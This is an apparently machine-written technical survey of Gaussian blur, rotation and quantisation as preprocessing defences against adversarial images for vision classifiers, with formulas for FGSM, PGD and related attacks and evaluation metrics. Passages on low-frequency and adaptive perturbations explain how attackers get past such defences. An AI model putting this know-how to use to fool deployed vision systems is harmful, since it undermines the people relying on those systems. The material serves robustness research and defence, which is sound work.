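# Gaussian blur, rotation and quantisation as defences against adversarial images

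## Adversarial perturbations and how a preprocessing defence is judged

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong output. The altered image usually looks the same as the original to a person. In the best-known example, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), the classifier GoogLeNet correctly labelled a photograph as a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after a change of about one step on the 8-bit pixel scale. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019), a review of the field, compares such images to optical illusions, except that people design illusions by hand and an algorithm computes the perturbation.

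Many proposed defences alter the image before it enters the model. Among those that need the least computation are Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood; rotation, which moves the picture relative to the pixel grid and is often combined with a small shift; and quantisation, which rounds pixel values to fewer levels. Whether any of them helps depends a good deal on how the attacker computed the perturbation and what the attacker knew at the time.

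### How an attacker computes a perturbation

A classifier f takes an image x as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel, and returns a score for every class. Its developers train it with a loss function J, which is large when the model gives the correct class y a low probability. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights and adjust the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the pixel values instead. This gives one number for each pixel value, and its sign shows whether raising or lowering that value would increase the loss. A single backward pass through the network computes all of these numbers.

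The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, uses only their signs:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x), y)\big)$$

Here ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to any pixel value, for example 3 out of 255. Every pixel value with a non-zero gradient changes by ε, up or down. This per-pixel limit is an L∞ bound. The main alternative, an L2 bound, limits the Euclidean length of the whole change and lets individual pixel values change more.

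Goodfellow and colleagues used a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its n inputs, to explain why such small changes matter. If the average weight has magnitude m, moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel moves by more than before. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. With ε = 3/255 and, for example, weights of magnitude 0.01, the output shifts by about 17.7. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel and would typically shift it by about 0.05. The perturbation's effect therefore depends on its alignment with the model's weights and hardly at all on its size, which is the reason to hope that a crude operation on the image might make it harmless.

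Researchers dispute how far the linear account holds for deep networks. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test on networks whose output is exactly linear within regions of the input space. The original image and its FGSM counterpart lay in different regions, and the FGSM direction crossed significantly more region boundaries than a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation. However, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, moved in a straight line from original images to adversarial ones and found that the target class's score changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9. Both findings can be true, since a curve with many small kinks may still rise steadily. But the networks are not exactly linear, so one large step in the gradient's direction is not guaranteed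 to be the best one.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(f(x^{t}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size, S is the set of permitted perturbations and Π is a projection back into that set. For an L∞ bound the projection is simple clipping: any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit. FGSM is the one-step case. A typical recent configuration, from Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026), in *Dithering Defense*, uses a budget of 3/255 and 50 steps of 4ε/50 each, or about a quarter of a pixel level per step. The steps add up to four times the budget, so a pixel has room to reverse course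 when the gradient changes sign.

Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture applies to the function the attacker differentiates, which may not be the system the defender runs.

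Other attacks recur in tests of preprocessing:

- **MI-FGSM** adds momentum. Each step follows a running sum of past gradients, $g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \nabla_x J / \lVert \nabla_x J \rVert_1$, in which the factor μ controls how quickly old gradients fade. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, computed perturbations on one network, Inception v3, and tried them on another, Inception v4. The success rate was 22.8% for the iterated attack without momentum and 48.8% with it.
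- **SIA**, the structure invariant attack, cuts the image into blocks (three by three in the original tests), applies a different random transformation to each block, and averages the gradient over 20 such scrambled copies. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Invariant Transformation for better Adversarial Transferability*, built it on top of MI-FGSM.
- **DeepFool** looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, replace the model's decision boundary with a flat approximation, step to the nearest point on it, and repeat until the label flips.
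- **The Carlini-Wagner attack** minimises $\lVert\delta\rVert_2^2 + c \cdot h(x+\delta)$, where δ is the perturbation, c is a constant that the attacker tunes, and h measures how far the wrong class still is from winning. A margin setting, κ, makes the attack push on until the wrong class leads by a chosen amount.

Dong and Wang's groups designed MI-FGSM and SIA to transfer between models. Adding a blur in front of a model in effect makes it a slightly different model, so a perturbation that transfers well is more likely to survive the blur. Belousov and colleagues accordingly rank the attacks, from weakest to strongest, as PGD, MI-FGSM and SIA.

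Undoing DeepFool is an easier test of a defence than undoing PGD at a comparable budget. DeepFool stops as soon as the label flips, then lengthens the perturbation by only 2% to clear the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0 has an objective that likewise doesn't reward going further. The resulting images lie just past the boundary, where almost any disturbance may send them back, whereas PGD keeps raising the loss until it runs out of steps. Even saving an image in an ordinary file format can weaken a very small perturbation. Carlini and Wagner found that rounding their results to whole pixel values slightly weakened them, so they added a search over neighbouring pixel values to compensate.

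### A step in front of the model

A preprocessing defence applies a transformation T to the input, so the system computes f(T(x)) instead of f(x). Its appeal is mainly that f itself does not change. The main alternative, adversarial training, requires generating attacks throughout training and feeding the perturbed images to the model. Belousov and colleagues call this computationally prohibitive for large-scale pre-training. It also does not fit the way people now use vision foundation models, which are large networks that one developer trains once and many others reuse with the weights frozen. An attack on such a network threatens every application built on it, and the people running those applications often cannot retrain the network, or would break its link to a language model if they did.

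A preprocessing step T needs no retraining and no access to the model's weights, so the same code works in front of any model that accepts images. Blurring or rounding also takes very little computing time compared with the model itself. Heavier methods, such as removing noise with a diffusion model, lose part of this advantage because they run a second neural network on every input.

### What the attacker knows

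A claim that a defence works means little without a threat model, which states the attacks the defence should withstand. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one chosen label (a targeted attack). The capability is usually defined by the perturbation budget ε. Carlini and colleagues concede that a per-pixel limit matches real threats poorly, but think that a system that fails under this limit will almost certainly fail under realistic conditions.

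With preprocessing defences, knowledge makes the largest difference. An oblivious attacker knows the model f but ignores T, and looks for

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big)$$

An adaptive attacker knows T as well and optimises the perturbation through it:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} J\big(f(T(x+\delta)),\, y\big)$$

The defender classifies f(T(x + δ)) in both cases. The oblivious attacker chooses δ to fool f without accounting for T, and the defence relies on this mismatch. The adaptive attacker can include T when optimising δ, provided that gradients can pass through T, and attackers have ways to arrange this even when T rounds values or acts at random.

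Papers use different names for the same kind of attacker. *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) reports results against a "gray-box" attacker, who has the model's architecture and parameters but is unaware of the defence. Many papers follow this usage, so their gray-box attacker is the oblivious one. Belousov and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker with full access to the model, and "informed" for one who also knows about the preprocessing. Carlini and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the entire system, including the defence. A reader who sees "robust to white-box attacks" in an abstract therefore has to check which sense applies. In most of these papers, a black-box attacker does not know the model either and must query it or attack a substitute.

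Carlini and colleagues see "no justification" for studying an oblivious attacker, one who is unaware of the defence, and call success against one an "absolute bare-minimum". They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a nineteenth-century rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure when the enemy knows everything about its design except a small, replaceable secret such as a key. A blur of fixed width has no such secret, but a rotation can use an angle drawn afresh for each image, which the principle permits as long as the attacker may know the range of angles. Their strictness is warranted for security claims, but oblivious tests still show whether an operation disturbs perturbations at all, and a defence that fails them needs no further examination.

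### Measuring success

The preprocessing step T must remove the perturbation's effect, so that f(T(x′)) gives the correct label for an attacked image x′. It must also preserve the picture's content, so that f(T(x)) still gives the correct label for the untouched image x. Doing only one of these is trivial, since painting every image a uniform grey removes all perturbations and leaving images unchanged preserves all content.

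Belousov and colleagues tested dithering, a form of quantisation that passes each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours. Without a defence, the foundation model DINOv2 labelled 94.89% of clean test images correctly, but none under PGD with a budget of 3/255. Dithering to two levels per colour channel damaged the images so badly that the attack no longer mattered, with accuracy at 27.52% on clean images and 29.23% under PGD. At 20 levels, accuracy on clean images was as high as without a defence, but accuracy under PGD was only 7.86%.

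Two of the standard measures correspond to these tests. Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the model gets right with the defence switched on. Accuracy under attack is the same share for attacked images. Older work often reports the destruction rate instead, the share of successful adversarial images that are classified correctly again after a transformation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, define it as

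$$d = \frac{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\big[1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big]\,C(T(x'_k), y_k)}{\sum_k C(x_k, y_k)\,\big[1 - C(x'_k, y_k)\big]}$$

where C equals 1 if the model's label is correct and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts images that the model got right before the attack and wrong after it; the numerator counts those among them that T restores. Suppose a model labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, an attack flips 800 of these, and a blur restores 600. The destruction rate is 75%. It stays at 75% whether the blur leaves clean accuracy at 89% or drags it down to 60%, so a high destruction rate covers only the first test.

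Two further measures compare images and involve no model. They serve both to describe how visible an attack is (original against attacked image) and how much a defence degrades the picture (original against preprocessed image). Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is a logarithmic measure, in decibels, of the mean squared difference (MSE) between N pairs of pixel values:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - x'_i)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{255^2}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

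A higher PSNR means the attacked image is closer to the original. If an attack changes every pixel by 3 out of 255, the MSE is 9 and the PSNR is 20·log10(255/3), or about 38.6 dB, and the change is hard to see. Belousov and colleagues report roughly 40 dB for their attacked images at this budget, which is consistent with the calculation because an iterative attack may change some pixels by less than the limit. At a budget of 16, which Wang and colleagues used, the same calculation gives about 24 dB, so results at the two budgets describe very different attacks. PSNR measures the size of a perturbation but not whether it is aligned to mislead the model. Random noise of 3 levels per pixel also scores 38.6 dB, yet Kurakin and colleagues note that models misclassify adversarial images far more often than noisy ones, even when the noise is much larger.

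Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares local brightness, contrast and structure. For two matching windows a and b, with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_ab, it is

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}$$

The constants, usually c₁ = (0.01·255)² and c₂ = (0.03·255)², keep the fraction stable where the image is dark or flat. The score for a whole image is the average over all windows, and it reaches 1 only for identical images. Unlike PSNR, SSIM depends on where a change falls. For example, a perturbation of 3 levels, up and down in equal measure and unrelated to the picture, gives a PSNR of 38.6 dB in any window. SSIM stays at about 0.998 in a strongly textured window with a variance of 2,500, but drops to about 0.88 in a patch of clear sky with a variance of 4.

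## How Gaussian blur removes fine perturbations

In the weighted average that a Gaussian blur computes for each pixel, the weights follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, so near pixels count for more than distant ones. A neighbour u pixels across and v pixels down receives the weight

$$G(u,v) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\exp\left(-\frac{u^2+v^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

where σ, which the defender chooses, sets the width of the blur in pixels. The grid of weights is called the kernel. With σ = 1, a pixel supplies about 16% of its own new value, each of its four nearest neighbours about 10%, and each diagonal neighbour about 6%. The weights add up to 1, so a uniform area keeps its brightness. A perturbation that raises one pixel and lowers the next mostly cancels out in such an average, while one that brightens a whole patch by the same amount passes through unchanged.

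### Spatial frequency and the share that survives

Spatial frequency is how quickly a pattern varies across an image. For stripes whose brightness follows a cosine wave, the frequency f is the number of light-dark cycles per pixel. The finest stripes possible on a pixel grid alternate from one pixel to the next, so a cycle takes two pixels and f = 0.5. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels have f = 1/8. The Fourier transform splits any image or perturbation into a sum of such waves with different frequencies, directions and strengths. Smooth shading and broad shapes consist mainly of low frequencies, while fine texture and noise contain many high ones.

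Blurring an attacked image gives the same result as blurring the picture and the perturbation separately and then adding them. It is therefore possible to follow the perturbation alone, one wave at a time. Only the averaging across the stripes matters, because brightness is constant along them. Writing g for a one-dimensional Gaussian of width σ, the blurred wave is

$$\int g(u)\cos\big(2\pi f(x-u)\big)\,du = \cos(2\pi f x)\int g(u)\cos(2\pi f u)\,du = e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2 f^2}\cos(2\pi f x)$$

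The first step expands the cosine of a difference into a cosine term and a sine term. The sine term vanishes because g is symmetric, and the remaining integral is standard. Blurring keeps the stripes' position and spacing and multiplies their contrast by exp(−2π²σ²f²).

A blur with σ = 1 keeps about 0.7% of the contrast in the finest stripes (f = 0.5), 29% in stripes that repeat every four pixels and 73% in stripes that repeat every eight. The formula treats the image as continuous. A real kernel has weights only at whole pixels and keeps 1.4% of the contrast in the finest stripes, which is still negligible. Since σ and f appear in the formula only as a product, a blur with σ = 2 has the same effect on 16-pixel stripes as one with σ = 1 has on eight-pixel stripes. As a rule of thumb, a pattern loses half its contrast when it repeats every 5.3σ pixels.

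A perturbation need not look like stripes. If its values at different pixels are unrelated, like static on an old television, it contains all frequencies in equal measure. The variance of a weighted average of unrelated values is the original variance times the sum of the squared weights. For the Gaussian kernel this sum is 1/(4πσ²), so the typical amplitude falls to

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{\pi}}$$

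of its former size. This is 28% at σ = 1 and 14% at σ = 2. A perturbation of 3 levels per pixel shrinks to about 0.85 of a level at σ = 1.

Blurring weakens an attack more than the loss of amplitude suggests, because a perturbation works through its alignment with the model's weights. In the linear example above, a perturbation of 3/255 shifted the model's output by about 17.7. If the weights have no spatial structure, each pixel keeps 16% of its own perturbation after the blur, and the contributions from its neighbours are as likely to oppose the attack as to add to it. The shift therefore falls to about 2.8. This is a reduction of five-sixths, but the remaining shift is still far larger than the 0.05 that random noise of the original size would typically cause. If neighbouring weights tend to have the same sign, the neighbours' contributions add up and more of the attack survives. How well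 a blur works therefore depends on which spatial frequencies the model responds to.

### Truncated kernels and two related filters

The Gaussian curve never reaches zero, so software cuts the kernel off at the edge of a square window and rescales the remaining weights to add up to 1. A 9×9 window cuts off almost nothing when σ = 1. When σ = 3, the same window ends four pixels from the centre, where the weight is still 41% of the central one. The remaining weights have a standard deviation of about 2.2 pixels, so they blur coarse patterns about as much as a complete Gaussian of that width. Stripes that repeat every 16 pixels keep 67% of their contrast, compared with 68% for a complete Gaussian with σ = 2.2 and 50% for one with σ = 3. The abrupt edge also leaves the finest stripes with about 5% of their contrast, whereas a complete Gaussian with σ = 2.2 would remove them. A 19×19 window, which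 reaches three times σ on each side, avoids both problems. Anyone comparing published results for "σ = 3" therefore also needs to know the kernel size.

A mean filter gives every pixel in the window the same weight. The 3×3 version cuts unstructured noise to a third of its amplitude, but its effect varies unevenly with frequency. It completely removes stripes that repeat every three pixels, but leaves the finest stripes with a third of their contrast and with light and dark swapped.

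A median filter replaces each pixel value with the middle value in the window around it. It removes an isolated speck completely and keeps a straight edge sharp, whereas an average smears both. Because it isn't a weighted average, it has no fixed response to each frequency. It is particularly weak against FGSM, which moves almost every pixel value by the full budget, ε. In a flat patch of sky, all nine values in a 3×3 window then lie exactly ε above or below the original, and so does their median. The perturbation keeps its full size, and only some of its signs change. If the signs at different pixels are independent, about 64% of the pixels keep the sign the attacker chose.

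### Whether perturbations are high-frequency

The case for blur as a defence rests on the claim that adversarial perturbations consist mainly of fine, high-frequency patterns. This is plausible, since attackers want changes that people overlook, and networks use detail that people hardly see. Yin, Lopes and colleagues trained and tested networks on photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, after filtering out the low frequencies (*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, 2019). The remaining features were nearly invisible, but the networks still classified more than 50% of the images correctly.

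Testing the claim requires measuring a perturbation's spectrum. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which takes the Fourier transform of the perturbation in each colour channel, computes the power at each frequency, averages over all directions, and divides by the total. The study measures frequency in cycles per image. Dividing by the image's width in pixels gives cycles per pixel, which determines how much a given blur weakens each frequency. A pattern that repeats every eight pixels makes 28 cycles across a 224-pixel photograph but only four across an image from CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel pictures. Relative to the picture, a blur with σ = 1 on CIFAR-10 is as wide as one with σ = 7 on the larger photograph.

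Yin and colleagues ran PGD on every image in a test set and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. For a normally trained network, the energy was spread uniformly over the frequencies, as in the unstructured case worked out above, so a blur with σ = 1 would leave about 28% of the amplitude. These perturbations are high-frequency only in comparison with natural images, which have most of their energy at low frequencies. For an adversarially trained network, the perturbations shifted towards low frequencies and their spectrum resembled that of natural images.

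In a second experiment in the same paper, Yin and colleagues added single waves to images, one frequency at a time, and recorded the errors. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, normally trained networks were highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. If blur removes an attacker's high-frequency perturbations, the attacker can therefore look for errors at lower frequencies and should find them easily. For this reason, Yin and colleagues do not expect any method based on removing high frequencies to withstand a worst-case perturbation.

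They also warn that the statistics of adversarial perturbations are not well defined, because they depend on how the attacker constructs the perturbations. Later work found that the dataset also matters. In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) used the discrete cosine transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, to find which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a network's output. For normally trained CIFAR-10 networks these were high frequencies, and adversarial training shifted them lower. For ImageNet and its reduced version TinyImageNet, they were low to middle frequencies even without adversarial training. The results were similar across network architectures and image sizes, so Maiya and colleagues attribute the difference to the datasets.

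They then trained networks on images with part of the spectrum missing. Dropping 90% of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on TinyImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. Dropping most of the highest quarter had little or no effect except on CIFAR-10. This fits the attack results, since an attacker gains most by disturbing the frequencies that a network has learned to use. So a success for blur on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence that it will work on larger photographs.

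Maiya and colleagues object to using blur experiments as evidence about the nature of perturbations. They argue that the early success of blur and JPEG compression entrenched a mistaken belief. Accuracy recovered when a defence removed high frequencies, so researchers concluded that the attack must be a high-frequency phenomenon. The control experiment would remove low frequencies instead, but those also carry most of the information about the correct label, so accuracy would fall for that reason alone. The objection is sound, but the recovered accuracy is still real for the attack, network and dataset tested.

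Other studies support this. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) found that PGD perturbations against an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network were mainly at low frequencies, as Yin and colleagues had found. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, applied the Fourier transform to the pixel gradient that attacks follow and found that the frequencies a model is sensitive to depend on its dataset, training method and architecture. However, *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) still described the findings on high and low frequencies as contradictory.

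*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) compares the frequency spectra of 20-step PGD perturbations. A normally trained vision transformer on ImageNet relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart. It relied more on middle frequencies than either an adversarially trained transformer or a classifier built on a diffusion model's features. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) used PGD to attack vision-language models, which take images and text together, and projected the perturbation into one frequency band after every step. On 400 samples with a perturbation budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with low frequencies and 82% with high ones.

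That last result is the most damaging one for the general claim because it concerns what an attacker can do, not just what an unrestricted attack happens to produce. Ordinary PGD may put much of its perturbation's energy where a blur removes it, but an attacker doesn't have to. Part of the older dispute is also over the meaning of "high-frequency". Yin and colleagues define it by comparison with natural images, while Maiya and colleagues split their 64 frequency bands in the middle, so a flat spectrum is high-frequency by the first definition but neither high nor low by the second.

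### Perturbations confined to low frequencies

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) restricted the Carlini-Wagner attack to the lowest frequencies of the cosine transform. At each step they transformed the gradient, discarded the higher frequencies, and updated only those that remained. With the lowest eighth of the frequencies in each direction, the attack adjusted only 2,352 numbers, one sixty-fourth of the usual count, and still succeeded on every image. It succeeded on 95.5% of images with the lowest sixteenth in each direction, and on 56% with the lowest thirty-second.

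Restricting the attack to the lowest eighth of the frequencies raised its mean squared error to 2.5 times that of the unrestricted attack, a typical change of 2.1 pixel levels instead of 1.3. Both are hard to see. Guo and colleagues did not test a blur, but the formula above gives a good idea of the outcome. The restricted perturbation contains nothing that repeats faster than every 16 pixels along either axis. A blur with σ = 1 leaves at least 86% of the amplitude of each of its components, compared with 28% for an unstructured perturbation. To halve the fastest of these components, the defender would need a σ of about 2, which also removes much of the picture's fine detail.

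Guo and colleagues tested two other operations that mainly disturb fine detail, JPEG compression and rounding to 3 bits. They used a black-box attack that starts from a wrongly classified image and moves gradually towards the original, checking the model's output along the way. The attack made no progress against either operation when it drew its random steps from all frequencies, but with steps drawn from low frequencies it got past both within 30,000 queries, without using any knowledge of which operation was in place.

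Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, tried the idea on the preprocessing steps from the four best entries in a 2017 defence competition at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The steps were median smoothing, a trained denoising network, random resizing and padding, and a mixture of rotations, shifts, shears and zooms. They put each step in front of an adversarially trained network. They used an oblivious attack, computing MI-FGSM on the network without the preprocessing.

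On average over the four defences, low-frequency perturbations succeeded far more often than unrestricted ones. They also consistently did better than perturbations confined to middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, so the advantage can't come only from searching fewer dimensions. Against the trained denoiser, which had won the competition, low-frequency perturbations succeeded as often as they did with no preprocessing. Smoothing the perturbation with a Gaussian filter gave similar results. A group including Sharma had already won a 2018 attack competition by smoothing the gradient this way at every step. This in effect blurs the perturbation in advance, so the defender's blur has little left to remove.

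Sharma and colleagues found that the low-frequency attack did no better than the ordinary attack against undefended networks, and sometimes did worse. It also didn't help on CIFAR-10, where the success rate against an adversarially trained network fell from 54.6% with all 32 frequencies in each direction to 26.5% with only four. They attribute this to the narrow range of frequencies in such small images. At the competition's budget of 16/255, low-frequency perturbations were visible as smooth blotches, while ordinary ones of the same size were much harder to see. A defender who blurs may therefore push an attacker with a large budget towards changes that people can notice. The images from Guo and colleagues didn't have this problem because their typical change was about 2 levels rather than 16.

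An attacker can also make a low-frequency perturbation without choosing a frequency band. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that adjusts an image's compressed representation inside a generative model and then decodes it into pixels. The decoder tends to produce smooth structure, so the perturbation's energy concentrates near zero frequency, while the energy of attacks that adjust pixels directly extends into higher frequencies. An adaptive attacker can also compute gradients through the blur, which suppresses their high frequencies.

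### Early experiments with blur

In the first tests of blur against adversarial images, the attackers did not know about the defence. In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues applied blur, random noise and JPEG compression to 1,000 ImageNet images attacked with a perturbation budget of 16. For attacks that take many steps, the destruction rate, which is the share of adversarial images classified correctly after the operation, could reach 80% to 90%. None of the three operations restored every image. Changes of brightness and contrast, which leave fine patterns intact, restored less than 5% of the images from FGSM and the basic iterative attack.

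FGSM images survived blurring best, and images from an iterative attack that aims for the class the network considers least likely survived worst. The order was the same when Kurakin and colleagues printed the attacked images and photographed them with a phone. At a perturbation budget of 16, 12.5% of the FGSM images and 72.2% of the least-likely-class images stopped fooling the network. They suggest that iterative attacks rely on subtle adjustments between exact pixel values, which are easily disrupted. The least-likely-class attack fooled the network almost every time on unaltered images, and FGSM did so much less often, so success against an undefended model is a poor guide to how well a perturbation survives blurring.

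Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, produced perturbations with a neural network trained for the purpose, which needs no gradient computation once training is over. They compared its output with iterative FGSM at a budget of 16 under blurs of four widths:

| Blur width σ | Destruction rate, iterative FGSM | Destruction rate, generated perturbations |
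|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 8.0% | 3.2% |
| 1.25 | 23.0% | 8.0% |

The zeros in the first row are unsurprising because at σ = 0.5 a pixel still supplies 62% of its own new value. Even at σ = 1.25, blur restored fewer than a quarter of the images, far below the best rates Kurakin and colleagues reported. Those rates came from tests of several operations and included the fragile least-likely-class attack, so the two results don't conflict. The large perturbation budget also helps explain the low rates. At σ = 1.25, an unstructured perturbation of 16 levels shrinks to about 3.6, which is still more than the full budget of 3 in some recent tests.

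Poursaeed and colleagues repeated the test on semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel. Their attack tried to make the network label street photographs according to a map chosen by the attacker. With a perturbation limit of 10, 96.3% of the pixels matched that map without a blur and 69.6% matched after a blur with σ = 1.25. With a limit of 5, the share fell from 87.0% to 57.1%. The blur reduced the match more for the smaller perturbation, but most pixels still matched in both cases.

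Wong, Cicek and Soatto (2020), in *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, measured more precisely how far a larger budget makes up for a blur. They attacked a network that estimates the distance to each point in a road scene from a single photograph, trying to make the whole scene appear 10% closer or farther away. With a budget of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 5 levels out of 255, the network's estimates for the blurred image were still within about 3% of the attacker's target. A perturbation with no effect would have missed it by roughly 10%. Without a blur, the attack reached the same 3% with a budget of 0.002, a tenth as large.

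This comparison allows the attacker a larger perturbation, which a threat model with a fixed budget would not. The larger perturbation was still very hard to see. Wong and colleagues showed 28 people 40 pairs of images, 20 of which included an image perturbed at the larger budget, and participants spotted one of the 20 on average. In the same study, blur and adversarial training gave similar protection at the smallest budget, but adversarial training was clearly better at larger ones. Wong and colleagues think that the blur no longer corrupts the perturbation enough at those budgets.

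## How rotation and shifts move a perturbation out of place

A blur shrinks a perturbation, but a rotation or shift by itself only moves it along with the picture. If R is the operation, x the original image and δ the perturbation, then R(x + δ) = Rx + Rδ, so the whole perturbation still lies over the same parts of the picture. Any benefit must therefore come from the model, which may respond differently to the moved picture and perturbation than it did to the originals.

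### Why a moved perturbation loses its effect

Let L(x) be the loss J(f(x), y) that the attacker tries to raise. A small perturbation raises it by about

$$\delta \cdot \nabla L(x)$$

which means multiplying the change in each pixel value by the gradient for that value and adding up the products. The attacker chose the signs in δ to make nearly all of these products positive. After the rotation, the rise is about

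$$R\delta \cdot \nabla L(Rx)$$

Here ∇L(Rx) is the gradient at the rotated image, which an oblivious attacker never computed. If it equalled the original gradient rotated by the same angle, the products would be unchanged and the attack would work just as well. The more it differs from that rotated gradient, the more products change sign and cancel others.

Rotation would not protect a model that gave every image and its rotated version identical scores. The model's loss would satisfy L(Rz) = L(z) for every image z, including the attacked one, so a perturbation that fooled it before the rotation would still fool it afterwards. Rotation works as a defence only because models' scores change when an image is rotated, and the same sensitivity can make them misclassify a rotated image that nobody has attacked.

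In the linear example from the first section, a perturbation of 3/255 moved the model's output by about 17.7. If the defender shifts the image by one pixel, each weight is multiplied by the change that the attacker computed for its neighbour. When neighbouring weights are unrelated, these products mostly cancel, and the perturbation moves the output by only about 0.05, as random noise would. A blur with σ = 1 reduced the movement to about 2.8.

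Coarser patterns survive a shift better. If the weights and the perturbation both follow a cosine wave of frequency f, a shift of d pixels across the stripes multiplies the attack's effect by cos(2πfd). A one-pixel shift fully reverses the effect of the finest stripes, which repeat every two pixels, and removes the effect of stripes that repeat every four. Stripes that repeat every eight pixels keep 71% of their effect, and those that repeat every 16 keep 92%. A blur with σ = 1 keeps almost the same amounts, 73% and 93%, so low-frequency perturbations that survive a narrow blur should also survive a one-pixel shift.

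A longer shift can move coarse perturbations out of place. If a pattern repeats every 16 pixels, moving it by four pixels reduces its effect to zero in the linear model and, unlike a wide blur, removes none of the picture's detail. The shift weakens the perturbation less in real networks, because training teaches them to recognise coarse shapes in many positions.

### How far a rotation moves each pixel

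With the centre of the image as the origin, a rotation by θ sends the pixel at (u, v) to

$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta$$

Rotating an image by an angle θ moves a pixel at distance r from the centre by 2r·sin(θ/2). On a 224-pixel image, the corners are about 158 pixels from the centre, so a rotation of 1° moves them by about 2.8 pixels. The middle of each edge moves by about 2 pixels, and a pixel 10 pixels from the centre moves by less than 0.2 pixels. The average movement is 1.5 pixels, but about a fifth of the image moves by less than one pixel.

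Within a small region, a slight rotation is nearly the same as a shift. Across a square of 14 by 14 pixels, the displacement from a 1° rotation varies by only about a quarter of a pixel in each direction. Rotating the whole image therefore acts like applying a small shift to each region, with a different length and direction for each.

In the linear example with unrelated weights, a pixel keeps part of its own perturbation only if it moves by less than one pixel both horizontally and vertically. At 1°, this happens only in a central square about 115 pixels wide, which covers a quarter of the image's area. Pixels there keep a quarter of their perturbation on average, so the attack retains about 6.5% of its effect and moves the output by 1.2 instead of 17.7. At 5°, the corners move by almost 14 pixels, and the remaining effect is no larger than that of random noise. An attacker who expects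 a small rotation could concentrate the perturbation near the centre, where pixels move least.

### Strides and patch grids

In a convolutional network, a layer computes the same weighted sum at many positions, and the stride is the distance between those positions. With a stride of 1, moving the image by one pixel moves the layer's output by one pixel. With a stride of 2, the layer skips every other position, so after a one-pixel shift it computes sums at the places it skipped before. Strides multiply from layer to layer. ResNet-50, a common network for ImageNet, has a total stride of 32 and reduces a 224-pixel image to a 7 by 7 grid of cells. Away from the edges, only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels is sure to reproduce the same features in new cells.

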